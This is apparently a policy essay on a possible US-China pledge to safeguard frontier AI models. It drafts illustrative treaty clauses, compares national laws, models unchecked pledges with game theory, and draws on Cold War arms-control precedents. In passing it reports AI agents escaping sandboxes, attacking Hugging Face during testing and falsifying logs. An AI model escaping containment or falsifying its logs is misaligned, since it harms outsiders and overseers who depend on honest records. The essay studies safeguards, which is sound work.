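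Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. China's defense ministry had independently taken a similar position in March, when a spokesman said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But the U.S. and China have both been reluctant to endorse shared wording on military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that earlier in 2026 they declined to join a declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain.

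The missing definitions matter most in a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on machine recommendations. A commander who approved everything the software suggested would still count as "involved" under any of Bessent's versions.

In early December the American and Chinese militaries were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views inside the American administration. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days. The memorandum or the action plan could include a sentence on AI, though neither government has said that it will.

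### A clause modeled on Article 1

The three clauses below are illustrations, written to show what different kinds of wording would do. No government has proposed them.

> **Illustration A (general duty).** Each Party undertakes to maintain, and to improve as it deems necessary, the organizational and technical arrangements that guard frontier AI models under its jurisdiction against accidental or unauthorized use, including any action by an AI system that no responsible person has permitted.

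This clause fixes one defect of the 1971 text. The new punctuation makes "as it deems necessary" apply only to "improve", so the duty to maintain is unconditional. The clause also omits the word "existing", so a party would have to maintain any safeguards it added later.

The duty to maintain still has a weakness that nuclear drafters didn't face. A lock kept in good repair protects a warhead about as well after ten years, because the warhead gains no ability to defeat it. AI agents improve with every generation, so a developer could keep the same sandbox in perfect order while newer models became able to escape it, and its government would still have complied with the letter of the clause. Writing "maintain the effectiveness of" would close this gap, but only if somebody measured effectiveness, for example with staged escapes.

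Illustration A would hardly go out of date, because the only technology it names is the frontier model. It would also be the easiest to sign, because Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control is already close to it and Washington would have to change little at home. Opposition is most likely in the United States, where critics of China could argue that Beijing would get credit for safeguards nobody had seen. Trump might also dislike the legal force of "undertakes". At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's call for safety cooperation.

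### A clause naming minimum measures

> **Illustration B, named measures.** Each Party shall ensure that every developer under its jurisdiction that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations:
> (a) lets nobody copy the model's weights without the approval of two authorized people;
> (b) gives the model no route to the live internet during training, directly or through another system;
> (c) lets no AI agent change its own permissions, logs or monitor; and
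> (d) stops any run within 30 minutes of a serious alert, unless a named person has recorded why the alert is false.
> These duties apply from the start of training until the developer deletes or publishes the weights.

These are mostly yes-or-no duties, so each government would know what it had to do and could tell when it had failed. But each measure covers only the situation its drafter had in mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, not trained, so measure (b) would not have applied to them. Adding "or testing" would cover that case, but it would also forbid tests that need internet access, such as the one the UK's AI Security Institute ran. A drafter would probably have to allow such tests under a separate rule, with live supervision and a list of permitted sites.

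A developer could also follow the wording of a pledge but avoid its purpose by changing what falls under it. It could call most alerts "moderate", train a model with slightly less computation than the threshold, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and treat the smaller one as exempt.

The threshold would become outdated quickly even if nobody tried to avoid it. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need only about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The clause would then not cover some new models as dangerous as those it was written for. Some of the measures would also become outdated, because what counts as a route to the internet depends on what agents can exploit. For example, few people drafting in May 2026 would have thought to mention a message board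 inside a software service.

The parties could put the measures in an annex and review it every year. But if changes needed both sides' consent, the annex would still become outdated whenever relations were bad. The parties could instead let the measures lapse after, say, three years unless both renewed them. This would keep people from mistaking an outdated list for protection, but it would also let either side end the duties by doing nothing.

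Washington would probably resist Illustration B more than Beijing would. Most of the burden would fall on the American developers with the most capable closed models, while Chinese developers that publish their weights would be free of the duties from the day of release. Bessent told CNBC that keeping American developers' technological lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump has objected to anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

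Beijing could have a different objection, that each named measure is an attempt to slow China down. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan argues that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its advantage. A Chinese official who shares that view might suspect the measures, especially if only American engineers had drafted the list.

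### A clause tied to an outside standard

> **Illustration C, an outside standard.** Each Party shall ensure that every developer under its jurisdiction protects the weights of its frontier AI models at least to Security Level 3, as defined in the edition of the standard that both Parties have most recently accepted.

Under this clause, diplomats would choose a level of protection, and the specialists who maintain the standard would work out which locks and checks that level requires. The clause would also give each government a text to copy into its own laws.

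RAND's security levels cover only the theft of model weights. A developer could meet Level 3 in full while its agents attacked other companies from a badly configured sandbox, so the clause would need a second standard for containment. RAND offers its scale only as a rough guide, so writing "Security Level 3" into a treaty before experts have agreed on a detailed test would encourage each side to certify itself under its own interpretation.

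If the clause named a particular edition of the standard, it would go out of date almost as fast as a list of measures. If it adopted each new edition automatically, whoever writes the standard could change the two governments' obligations without asking them, which few governments would accept. Illustration C instead requires both governments to accept each edition, so either could block an update.

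China would be the main opponent of this draft, because it would not readily let RAND, an American organization with close ties to the Pentagon, define its duties. A standard from an international body would be easier for China to accept. American and Chinese specialists already serve on the committee that writes AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). But such committees usually take two or three years to finish a standard. This committee's main AI standard, published in 2023, covers how an organization should manage AI risks but doesn't set a level of protection for model weights.

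Higher levels would make chip exports part of the negotiation. Level 4 requires weights to stay encrypted while a model runs, which takes suitable processors. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced chips to China, and it tightened those restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China could reasonably reply that the United States was demanding a form of protection while withholding some of the best equipment for it.

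A workable agreement would probably combine the general duty of Illustration A with a short annex of measures from Illustration B. The general duty would cover risks that the drafters did not foresee, and the annex would give each government specific measures to require of its companies. The agreement could add an outside standard later, once both sides have helped to write one.

### What "under its control" would mean for AI

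All three illustrations replace the 1971 phrase "under its control" with "under its jurisdiction". Governments own their warheads and command the soldiers who guard them. Companies hold most frontier models, and a government does not control a model merely because its developer has an office in the country.

International law would probably support a narrow reading of "control". A state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless the company exercises public powers or the state directs what it does. If an AI pledge kept the old phrase, a government could argue that it covered only models run by the government's own agencies. On that reading, the pledge would not cover the developers behind nearly all the incidents of 2026.

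"Jurisdiction" covers more, but it can also give two or three states a claim to the same model. For example, a Chinese company might rent American chips in a data center in a third country, an arrangement that the Commerce Department's November rules were meant to restrict. China has authority over the company, the third country over the building, and the United States over the further use of its chips, so each government could claim that another was responsible. To prevent this, a drafter could make the developer's home state responsible for the weights wherever they are, and require the state where the data center is located to help.

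When a defense ministry uses a model under contract, it may decide what the model does while the developer keeps the weights and can change them in the next update. The ministry should then be responsible for permissions and human approval, and the developer's home state for the security of the weights. The ministry usually belongs to that same state, but an ally that buys an American model would need to know which duties it had taken on.

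Diplomats solved a version of this problem in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, four years before the Accidents Measures Agreement. The treaty makes a state responsible for its nationals' activities in space, even when a private company carries them out, and requires the state to give those companies "authorization and continuing supervision". The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted this, and China joined in 1983. The wording would suit AI well because it would require a government to supervise developers without implying that it owns their models.

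An obligation to "ensure" that companies comply is not a guarantee that they will. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded that a state sponsoring a company to mine the deep seabed must pass suitable laws and make a real effort to enforce them, but is not automatically liable for every breach by the company. The same reading would make sense for AI. A government would not be in breach because one agent escaped, but it probably would be if it had no law binding its developers.

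### Laws, licenses and contracts

A government that wants to bind its developers can pass a law, attach conditions to a license, or put terms in a contract. The US federal government has used or tried all three, but little has lasted. In October 2023 President Biden used a Cold War law on defense production to require developers of very large models to tell the government how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of some model weights and attached security conditions to the sale of advanced chips, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

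State governments and the European Union have gone further, and China has its own set of rules.

| Instrument | What it requires on internal security | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, binding on the developer, that describes how it secures unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
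| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework much like California's, and incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure; the code lists measures | European Commission; up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
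| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody with legal power to do so | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Security duties and assessments, mainly for services offered to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since August 2023 |
| Chinese industry commitments | Safety teams, testing, and protection of data and infrastructure | No regulator | Voluntary since December 2024 |

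California's SB 53 resembles Article 1 more than any treaty proposal does. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework of their own security practices. They may redact details that would help an attacker. The 1971 pledge, by contrast, did not require its parties to disclose the arrangements they started with. A developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about following its framework. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest security could describe it honestly and comply.

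SB 53's incident rules have a large gap: a developer must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a developer noticed that a spy had copied its model but no one had been hurt, it would not have to report the theft under this law. A developer must also report a model's deception of it if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Lawyers could dispute whether the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case would qualify.

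New York first passed a stricter bill, then rewrote it to follow California's more closely. Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure aimed at frontier developers. A drafter relying on it should check its final text and effective date, since such a measure can change a lot after lawmakers have voted for it, as New York's did.

The European rules come closest to Illustration B. Developers following the code specify which attackers they mean to stop, including their own insiders and outsiders who do not work for a government. The code lists measures, such as strict limits on who can access the weights, but developers may substitute others that achieve the same goals. The protection lasts until the developer publishes or deletes the weights, and a model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights can already be downloaded. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum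 European fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then comply with the Act in some other way. The Act applies to American and Chinese developers if they put their models on the European market. It does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and it may not cover a model that never leaves the company. The EU could therefore have found it hard to apply the Act to OpenAI's unreleased research model in July.

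The White House accord covers some of what the European rules may miss, because internal controls can apply to models a company never releases. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit reported that he called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The outside auditor may be its most useful part, since an auditor who finds a weakness creates a record that directors would find awkward to ignore. The audit's value would depend largely on what the company lets the auditor see.

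China has mostly regulated the services that AI provides. Its 2023 rules exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they largely don't cover models during training or internal use. A national standard in effect since November 2025 deals mainly with training data and model outputs. The second edition of an official safety framework, from September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is only guidance. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, made voluntary safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024.

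The Chinese government could probably bind its developers faster than the American government could. Its officials can press a company in many ways, from license decisions to informal instructions, without first winning a vote. These methods would also make it hard for foreigners to tell whether an instruction existed, what it required, or whether officials had withdrawn it.

In the United States, developers' most detailed duties come from state laws, which the federal government does not control. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If he signed Illustration A, the federal government would be trying to remove some of the rules that help it keep its pledge.

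Illustration B would almost certainly need an act of Congress. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, which makes it harder for Trump to deliver on promises. Some Democrats want far more than safeguards, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so a modest law on safeguards could fail because one side thought it too weak and the other too strict.

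Contracts are quicker than legislation because the federal government could refuse to buy models from any developer that did not meet a named security level, without waiting for Congress to act. This would bind only companies that want the government's business, and the government could also use its purchasing power to remove limits on use. The Chinese spokesman's remarks in March answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

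### When a company rewrites its own pledge

Where the law sets no minimum, a government's promise rests on policies that companies can change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. When Anthropic first published it in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their dangers. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause on these grounds unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published plans for improving safeguards, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

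Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The company found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also pointed out, citing RAND, that no company could reach the highest level of security alone.

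Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and limiting risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the developer. If competition is reason enough to withdraw the promise, the promise offered little protection in the situation it was written for.

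Painter's concern is a reason to keep some yes-or-no duties in any pledge, even if the thresholds are crude. Anthropic's main argument is a good reason to make the pledge mutual, since a company that says it cannot stop alone should find it easier to accept a rule that also binds its rivals. The pauses of August 2026 complicate that argument a little, because Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some work without such a rule.

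A change of company policy could also put a government in breach of its pledge. If the United States had signed Illustration A in 2025 and counted Anthropic's promise to pause among the safeguards it had to maintain, Anthropic's policy revision in February 2026 would have removed one of those safeguards. The government would then have had to replace it or explain why the loss did not matter.

SB 53 would make such a change public but would not prevent it. A developer that materially changes its California framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. To keep its own pledge, a government would need notice before the change. A license could require a developer to give the regulator 60 days to object before weakening a listed safeguard, with an exception for emergency repairs. The developer could still improve its security at any time.

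## What a pledge achieves when nobody checks it

A notice rule like this would let a government see what its own developers were changing, but a rival government still couldn't see those changes. Article 1 left Washington and Moscow permanently without that view of each other. An AI pledge signed soon would probably start out the same way, since inspections take much longer to negotiate than a promise. Whether such a pledge is worth signing depends on what each side would do without it.

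People who favor unchecked pledges argue that a country has its own reasons to maintain safeguards even when nobody checks, because it is usually among the first to suffer if its bomb burns or its AI agent escapes. A pledge also gives officials who want better safeguards something to cite when they argue with the budget office, though the American record after 1971 contains no evidence that anyone used Article 1 this way. It may also make safeguards an ordinary subject for talks, which could later produce a firmer agreement.

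Research on treaties offers this view some support. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes a "managerial" school of scholars who found that states mostly keep their agreements, with little enforcement. These scholars usually blame lapses on vague wording, limited capacity, or social and economic change, and they think discussion and technical help work better than punishment.

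Downs and colleagues accept the finding that compliance is high but doubt the lesson drawn from it. They argue that governments comply because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Article 1 was very easy to comply with. Nobody has shown that either side broke it, but it is hard to say what would have counted as proof. The Lima promise on nuclear decisions also required little of Washington, which already followed that policy.

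The argument against unchecked pledges is that a state with enough self-interest in safeguards will adopt them without a pledge, while a state without it can pledge them and then quietly drop them. The other side, believing the safeguards are in place, then spends less on protecting its own hospitals and power grid from the cheater's accidents.

### Two states and one safeguard

A small example shows where each argument applies. Two states run the same dangerous technology, and each could adopt a safeguard that cuts its yearly chance of causing an accident by one percentage point. A state that adopts the safeguard loses 1.3 units a year. An accident causes a loss of 100 units for the state responsible and 60 for its rival.

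A state acting alone gains 1 percent of 100, or 1.0 a year, and pays 1.3, so it declines. If both states adopt the safeguard, each gains 1.0 from its own and 0.6 from the rival's, which makes 1.6 for a payment of 1.3. Both come out ahead by 0.3, but each would do better still by letting the other pay:

| Yearly result for one state | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts | +0.3 | −0.3 |
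| Does not adopt | +0.6 | 0 |

A state is 0.3 better off without the safeguard, whatever its rival does. An unchecked promise to adopt it would therefore probably fail, even though both states would benefit if both kept the promise.

If the safeguard's cost is below 1.0, each state wants it for its own protection, so an unchecked pledge should hold. Between 1.0 and 1.6, both states gain if both comply, but each needs some way to know that the other is complying. Above 1.6, the safeguard costs more than it is worth even if both adopt it.

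A pledge may be useful even when a safeguard costs less than 1.0, despite what the critics say, because a government can misjudge its own interests. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.8 and officials mistakenly think it cuts the risk by only half a point. They would value it at 0.5 and refuse to buy it, but a pledge might make them reconsider. Better information could even remove the need for checking in some cases. If the safeguard that costs 1.3 turned out to cut the risk by 1.5 points, each state would gain 1.5 from its own safeguard and buy it without any promise from the other.

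Checking helps by shortening the time a cheater can benefit. Suppose each state would permanently abandon the safeguard that costs 1.3 once it caught the other cheating. A secret cheater would gain 0.6 a year instead of 0.3 until the rival found out, and nothing afterwards. If the cheater values each year at 95 percent of the year before, cheating is worthwhile only if it can stay hidden for at least 14 years. If the safeguard cost 1.5, four years would be enough. Downs and colleagues find a similar pattern in a tariff model, where governments need longer punishments to sustain deeper tariff cuts, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

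A government in a technological race has less patience. If it expects the race to be decided soon and values each year at 70 percent of the year before, it would gain overall from cheating on the 1.3 safeguard even if the cheating stayed hidden for only two years.

Fear of losing the race also makes a state less willing to adopt the safeguard, because the safeguard slows development. Suppose it costs only 0.7 in money and staff, so that each state would normally adopt it alone. If the delay adds half a percentage point a year to the chance of losing, and the state values that loss at 120, the expected loss is 0.6. This brings the total back to 1.3, so the state declines.

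But if both states adopt the safeguard, both slow down equally and the extra 0.6 disappears. Each then comes out ahead by 0.9, three times as much as before. A state that cheated would still do 0.3 better, because it would save 0.7 and gain 0.6 in the race while losing 1.0 in protection. A race therefore makes mutual restraint more valuable, but it does not make an unchecked promise more reliable. Even a government that wrongly believes its rival is skipping safeguards has the same reason to skip its own.

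### Battlefield weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also stop carrying tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. Bush said he would do this whatever Moscow did, and invited Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps. Eight days later Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads for tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off Soviet ships. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992.

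These presidential nuclear initiatives had no inspections, and because they were speeches, nobody had defined the terms precisely. Outsiders did not know how many weapons the Soviet Union had. Estimates ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The difference is almost twice the number of tactical weapons the United States had deployed overseas.

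Even so, both sides did a great deal. The United States finished withdrawing weapons in 1992 and finished destroying weapons in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, although the Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime. Russia later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters and put the rest in central storage.

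Russia did not keep every promise, though. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials he could not say that Russia would carry out all of its pledges. By 2020 Washington had concluded that Russia no longer felt bound to eliminate the warheads for its ground forces. Washington relied mainly on its own intelligence and on remarks by Russian officers, since Moscow had released little information.

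Neither side had much to gain from cheating in 1991. Bush worried that a collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its weapons, and Moscow accepted for much the same reasons, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. Leaving nuclear shells scattered among restless republics would mainly have endangered Moscow. Later the Russian army grew much weaker than NATO's, and in 2008 the chief of Russia's General Staff described tactical nuclear weapons as a restraint on NATO's conventional forces. In the terms of the example, what Russia gave up by keeping the pledge had risen above 1.0. The United States had also hedged, because Pentagon civilians insisted on storing many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles. Washington didn't decide to retire these weapons until 2010.

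The initiatives are the best of the three cases for unchecked pledges, but they did not lead to firmer arrangements. The two countries agreed in March 1997 to explore measures on tactical weapons, and no measures followed. A safeguards pledge should be easier to keep than a disarmament pledge in one respect, because cheating on it saves some money but leaves a higher risk of accidents, while cheating on disarmament leaves the cheater with a usable weapon. But a government must pay for guards and monitors every year, including years when relations are bad, whereas it destroys a warhead only once.

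### Missiles without targets, 1994

In January 1994 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton announced that they would have their strategic missiles "detargeted" by 30 May (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994). The missiles would stay ready to fire, but their guidance systems would not routinely hold a target in the other country. In September the presidents declared that "important steps" had been taken (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security*, 1994).

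Nobody outside the two militaries could confirm that the missiles had no targets. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* explained that officers could reload the targets within minutes of receiving coded orders. An inspector who found a missile without a target could therefore not have known whether it would still be without one the next day.

Both sides probably kept the promise, because a cheater would have gained a few minutes at most. For the same reason, it did almost nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. It was mainly useful for accidents, since a missile launched by mistake does less harm if it is not aimed at a city. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* argued that the agreement made accidental nuclear war less likely, even though Russia had let no outside observers confirm the new settings. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, disagreed, arguing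 that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically return to its wartime target. If he was right, detargeting gave no protection against accidental Russian launches, and outsiders could not examine the Russian software to find out.

Yeltsin showed how easily a leader can make such promises when he announced in Paris in May 1997 that he would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected this to detargeting, or no longer aiming the missiles at those countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Even that added little because, as the Jamestown Foundation pointed out, Russia already had detargeting arrangements with the three NATO members that have nuclear weapons.

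Detargeting is the closest of the three cases to Article 1 in purpose, because each side adjusted its own weapons partly to make an accident less dangerous. But each side gave up almost nothing by detargeting, so the case is weak evidence that a state would keep an unchecked promise to run a locked-down laboratory for ten years.

### The secret Soviet program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits making or keeping biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States had announced the end of its own program in November 1969, and it destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union also signed the convention, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the country was then beginning a massive expansion of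 what became by far the largest such program ever undertaken.

Outsiders at first had only hints of the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The US government formally addressed Soviet violations for the first time in 1984. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), much better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's main institutes and defected in October 1989, and from Ken Alibek, a more senior official who followed in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected.

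Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program had existed. The U.S. State Department (2025) judges that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the program and still violates the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia denies this.

The cheater stood to gain far more here than in the other two cases, because it would have a class of weapon that its main rival had given up, and the rival would bear most of the harm. Sverdlovsk showed that the program also endangered Soviet citizens, but the leadership evidently accepted that risk.

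A lack of checking can also hurt a government that keeps its word. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that American intelligence agents spread false stories that the United States was secretly still making biological weapons. Soviet officials believed that the United States was producing more anthrax, which may have led them to massively expand their own anthrax work, according to the book the article describes. The United States had kept the treaty, but Moscow had no inspectors to confirm this. A government that hints at secret AI breakthroughs to impress a rival could persuade that rival to drop its safeguards.

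Voluntary reports have not made up for the lack of checks. Parties to the convention have exchanged information every year since 1987, but in 2024 only a little over 110 of the 186 took part. China has filed a report every year since 1989, but according to the State Department, it has never disclosed its former weapons program.

A safeguards pledge differs from the Biological Weapons Convention because breaking it yields no forbidden weapon and leaves the cheater more exposed to accidents. The difference is large for nuclear weapons, since leaving out a modern lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. It is smaller for AI, because a developer that skips safeguards may finish a more capable model first, and a government may want that lead as much as Soviet leaders wanted anthrax weapons.

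### Which AI controls would survive without checking

A drafter can sort AI controls by asking whether a developer would keep each one after learning that its rival had dropped it. The table gives rough judgments, based partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, when no international pledge was in force.

| Control | Reason to want it anyway | Cost in speed | Would an unchecked pledge hold? |
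|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies of the weights; two people to approve copying | A thief would take the company's main asset | Small | Probably |
| Logs and monitors that agents cannot change | Staff need to know what their agents did | Small | Probably |
| A working way to stop every run | An escaped agent can bring lawsuits and investigations | Small until someone uses it | Probably, for having it |
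| Monitoring of every run | Early warning of an escape | Moderate | For a while |
| Training without the live internet | Fewer attacks on outsiders | Moderate; agents practice on copies | Uncertain |
| Strict limits on researchers' access to weights | Protection against insiders | Moderate to large | Uncertain |
| Long pauses until safeguards catch up | Fewer severe accidents | Very large | No |
| Withholding a dangerous model's weights | Control over later use | Lost users and influence | Not for developers that rely on open release |

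The controls in the middle of the table are the hardest to judge. If monitoring takes 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers, as OpenAI estimated, a developer with a fixed number of chips would need 120 days for a training run that would otherwise take 100. OpenAI has voluntarily accepted this kind of extra computing, but after a public disaster. Two years later, a company three weeks behind its rival might decide that a lighter monitor was good enough.

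When OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models' internet access during training within weeks of each other, each could see that a main competitor was taking on a similar burden. This is some evidence that developers will accept such burdens together, but it doesn't show that either company would keep the restriction for long if the other quietly lifted it.

A pledge to pause for a long time almost certainly needs checking. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally because competitors might continue. The pauses in the summer of 2026 lasted weeks and followed incidents that embarrassed the companies, so they are poor evidence that a developer would stop for six months while a rival kept training.

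A developer also bears only part of what an accident costs its country. Suppose an accident costs the country 100, of which the company bears 30. The company would then pay at most 0.3 for the safeguard in the example, while its government should be willing to pay up to 1.0. If the safeguard costs between 0.3 and 1.0, the government has good reason to compel the company to adopt it, whatever the rival does. An unchecked pledge might do the most good here, by giving officials and legislators an argument for a domestic law they should want anyway.

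In the example, the safeguard always helped the rival, so the example does not apply to guarding model weights against the rival's spies. Suppose the rival has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing a model that would be worth 50 to it. A defense that stopped the theft would reduce the rival's expected gain by 5 a year. The owner would want that defense even without a pledge, and the rival may prefer that it did not exist.

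Better protection against theft could also change how both sides race. A government that can no longer count on stealing the leader's model may cut its own safeguards to catch up. But a leader that no longer fears theft can spend more time on safety. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The two governments would probably find it easier to promise each other RAND's SL3 than SL5. SL3 is meant to keep model weights from criminals, which both governments want, while SL5 is meant to stop the best state spies.

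## Checking a pledge without exposing the safeguards

A promise to keep agents off the live internet for years, or to stop training until safeguards catch up, would probably not last unless each side could see whether the other was keeping it. But a developer may have to reveal how its safeguards work to prove that they are good. American inspectors who examined how a Chinese developer protects its weights would learn where the weights are, who can reach them and which alarms a thief would have to avoid. These inspectors would also work for the government whose theft the developer has most reason to fear. Chinese inspectors in California would put American developers in the same position.

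### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many arms agreements. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why countries pay for arms races when a deal to limit arms would leave both sides better off. In their account, a country could remove this fear by letting its rival look around, but it often refuses because a rival that sees enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to plan an attack.

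In their model, a deal that depends on such access has to meet two requirements. The chance that the rival will detect cheating must be high enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of openness. The rival also must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

An invented example shows where the minimum comes from. A state is 10 units better off keeping a deal than having none. Cheating uses up 1 unit a year and gives the state a 10 percent chance each year of a breakthrough that would leave it 50 units better off than having no deal, so the expected gain from a year of cheating is 4 units. The state loses the 10 units if its rival detects the cheating or the breakthrough reveals it. The expected loss equals the expected gain when the rival has about a one in three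 chance of detecting the cheating each year. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough doubles to 20 percent, the expected gain rises to 9 units and the rival needs a detection chance of 87.5 percent.

This is a problem for any AI rule that slows development, because a developer that dropped the rule might benefit within months. The checks would have to be very good, so they would probably be very intrusive.

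How much a developer or state can safely show inspectors depends largely on what other secrets are in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the plutonium or enriched uranium for bombs with a ban on turning this material into weapons. The material comes from a few large plants that are hard to disguise. The weapons work is small and quick, looks much like testing ordinary explosives, and could happen on many different military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more. AI safeguards are closer to the weapons work, since a developer often keeps its weights, training methods and security systems on the same network. Most of the sites belong to civilian companies, which helps a little because inspectors are less likely to come across military secrets there.

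The two requirements conflicted in Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which contributed to the 2003 war. An AI developer that refuses an inspection may likewise be keeping its pledge.

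Most of the Cold War agreements covered arms that each side could monitor without the other's help. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit their armies or air forces. Outsiders can't check a developer's access controls without the developer's help. But Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. An inspection method that reveals less can therefore make a deal possible even if it catches no more cheaters.

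### Managed access

Managed access is one of two main ways to limit what a nuclear inspection reveals. The host plans the visit so that inspectors can reach particular places without seeing sensitive items. It may cover equipment, fix the route, limit the time and send an escort.

Norway and Britain tested this in December 2010 at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where Britain makes its warheads. British staff played the nuclear-armed state of "Torland" and Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania". *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two countries' joint paper, describes a frustrating visit. The hosts would not hand over plans of the building or discuss how they had built the warhead containers, and fire and explosives rules restricted the inspectors further. The inspectors left unable to tell how someone might divert material from the building or whether the hosts could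 fake a radiation measurement.

These allies needed to hide only real secrets from each other. They concluded that the two sides need to agree on detailed procedures well before any inspection, and that inspectors probably need several visits. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a similar exercise in which American and British teams negotiated the equipment and the rules before making the visit.

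### Instruments that report only pass or fail

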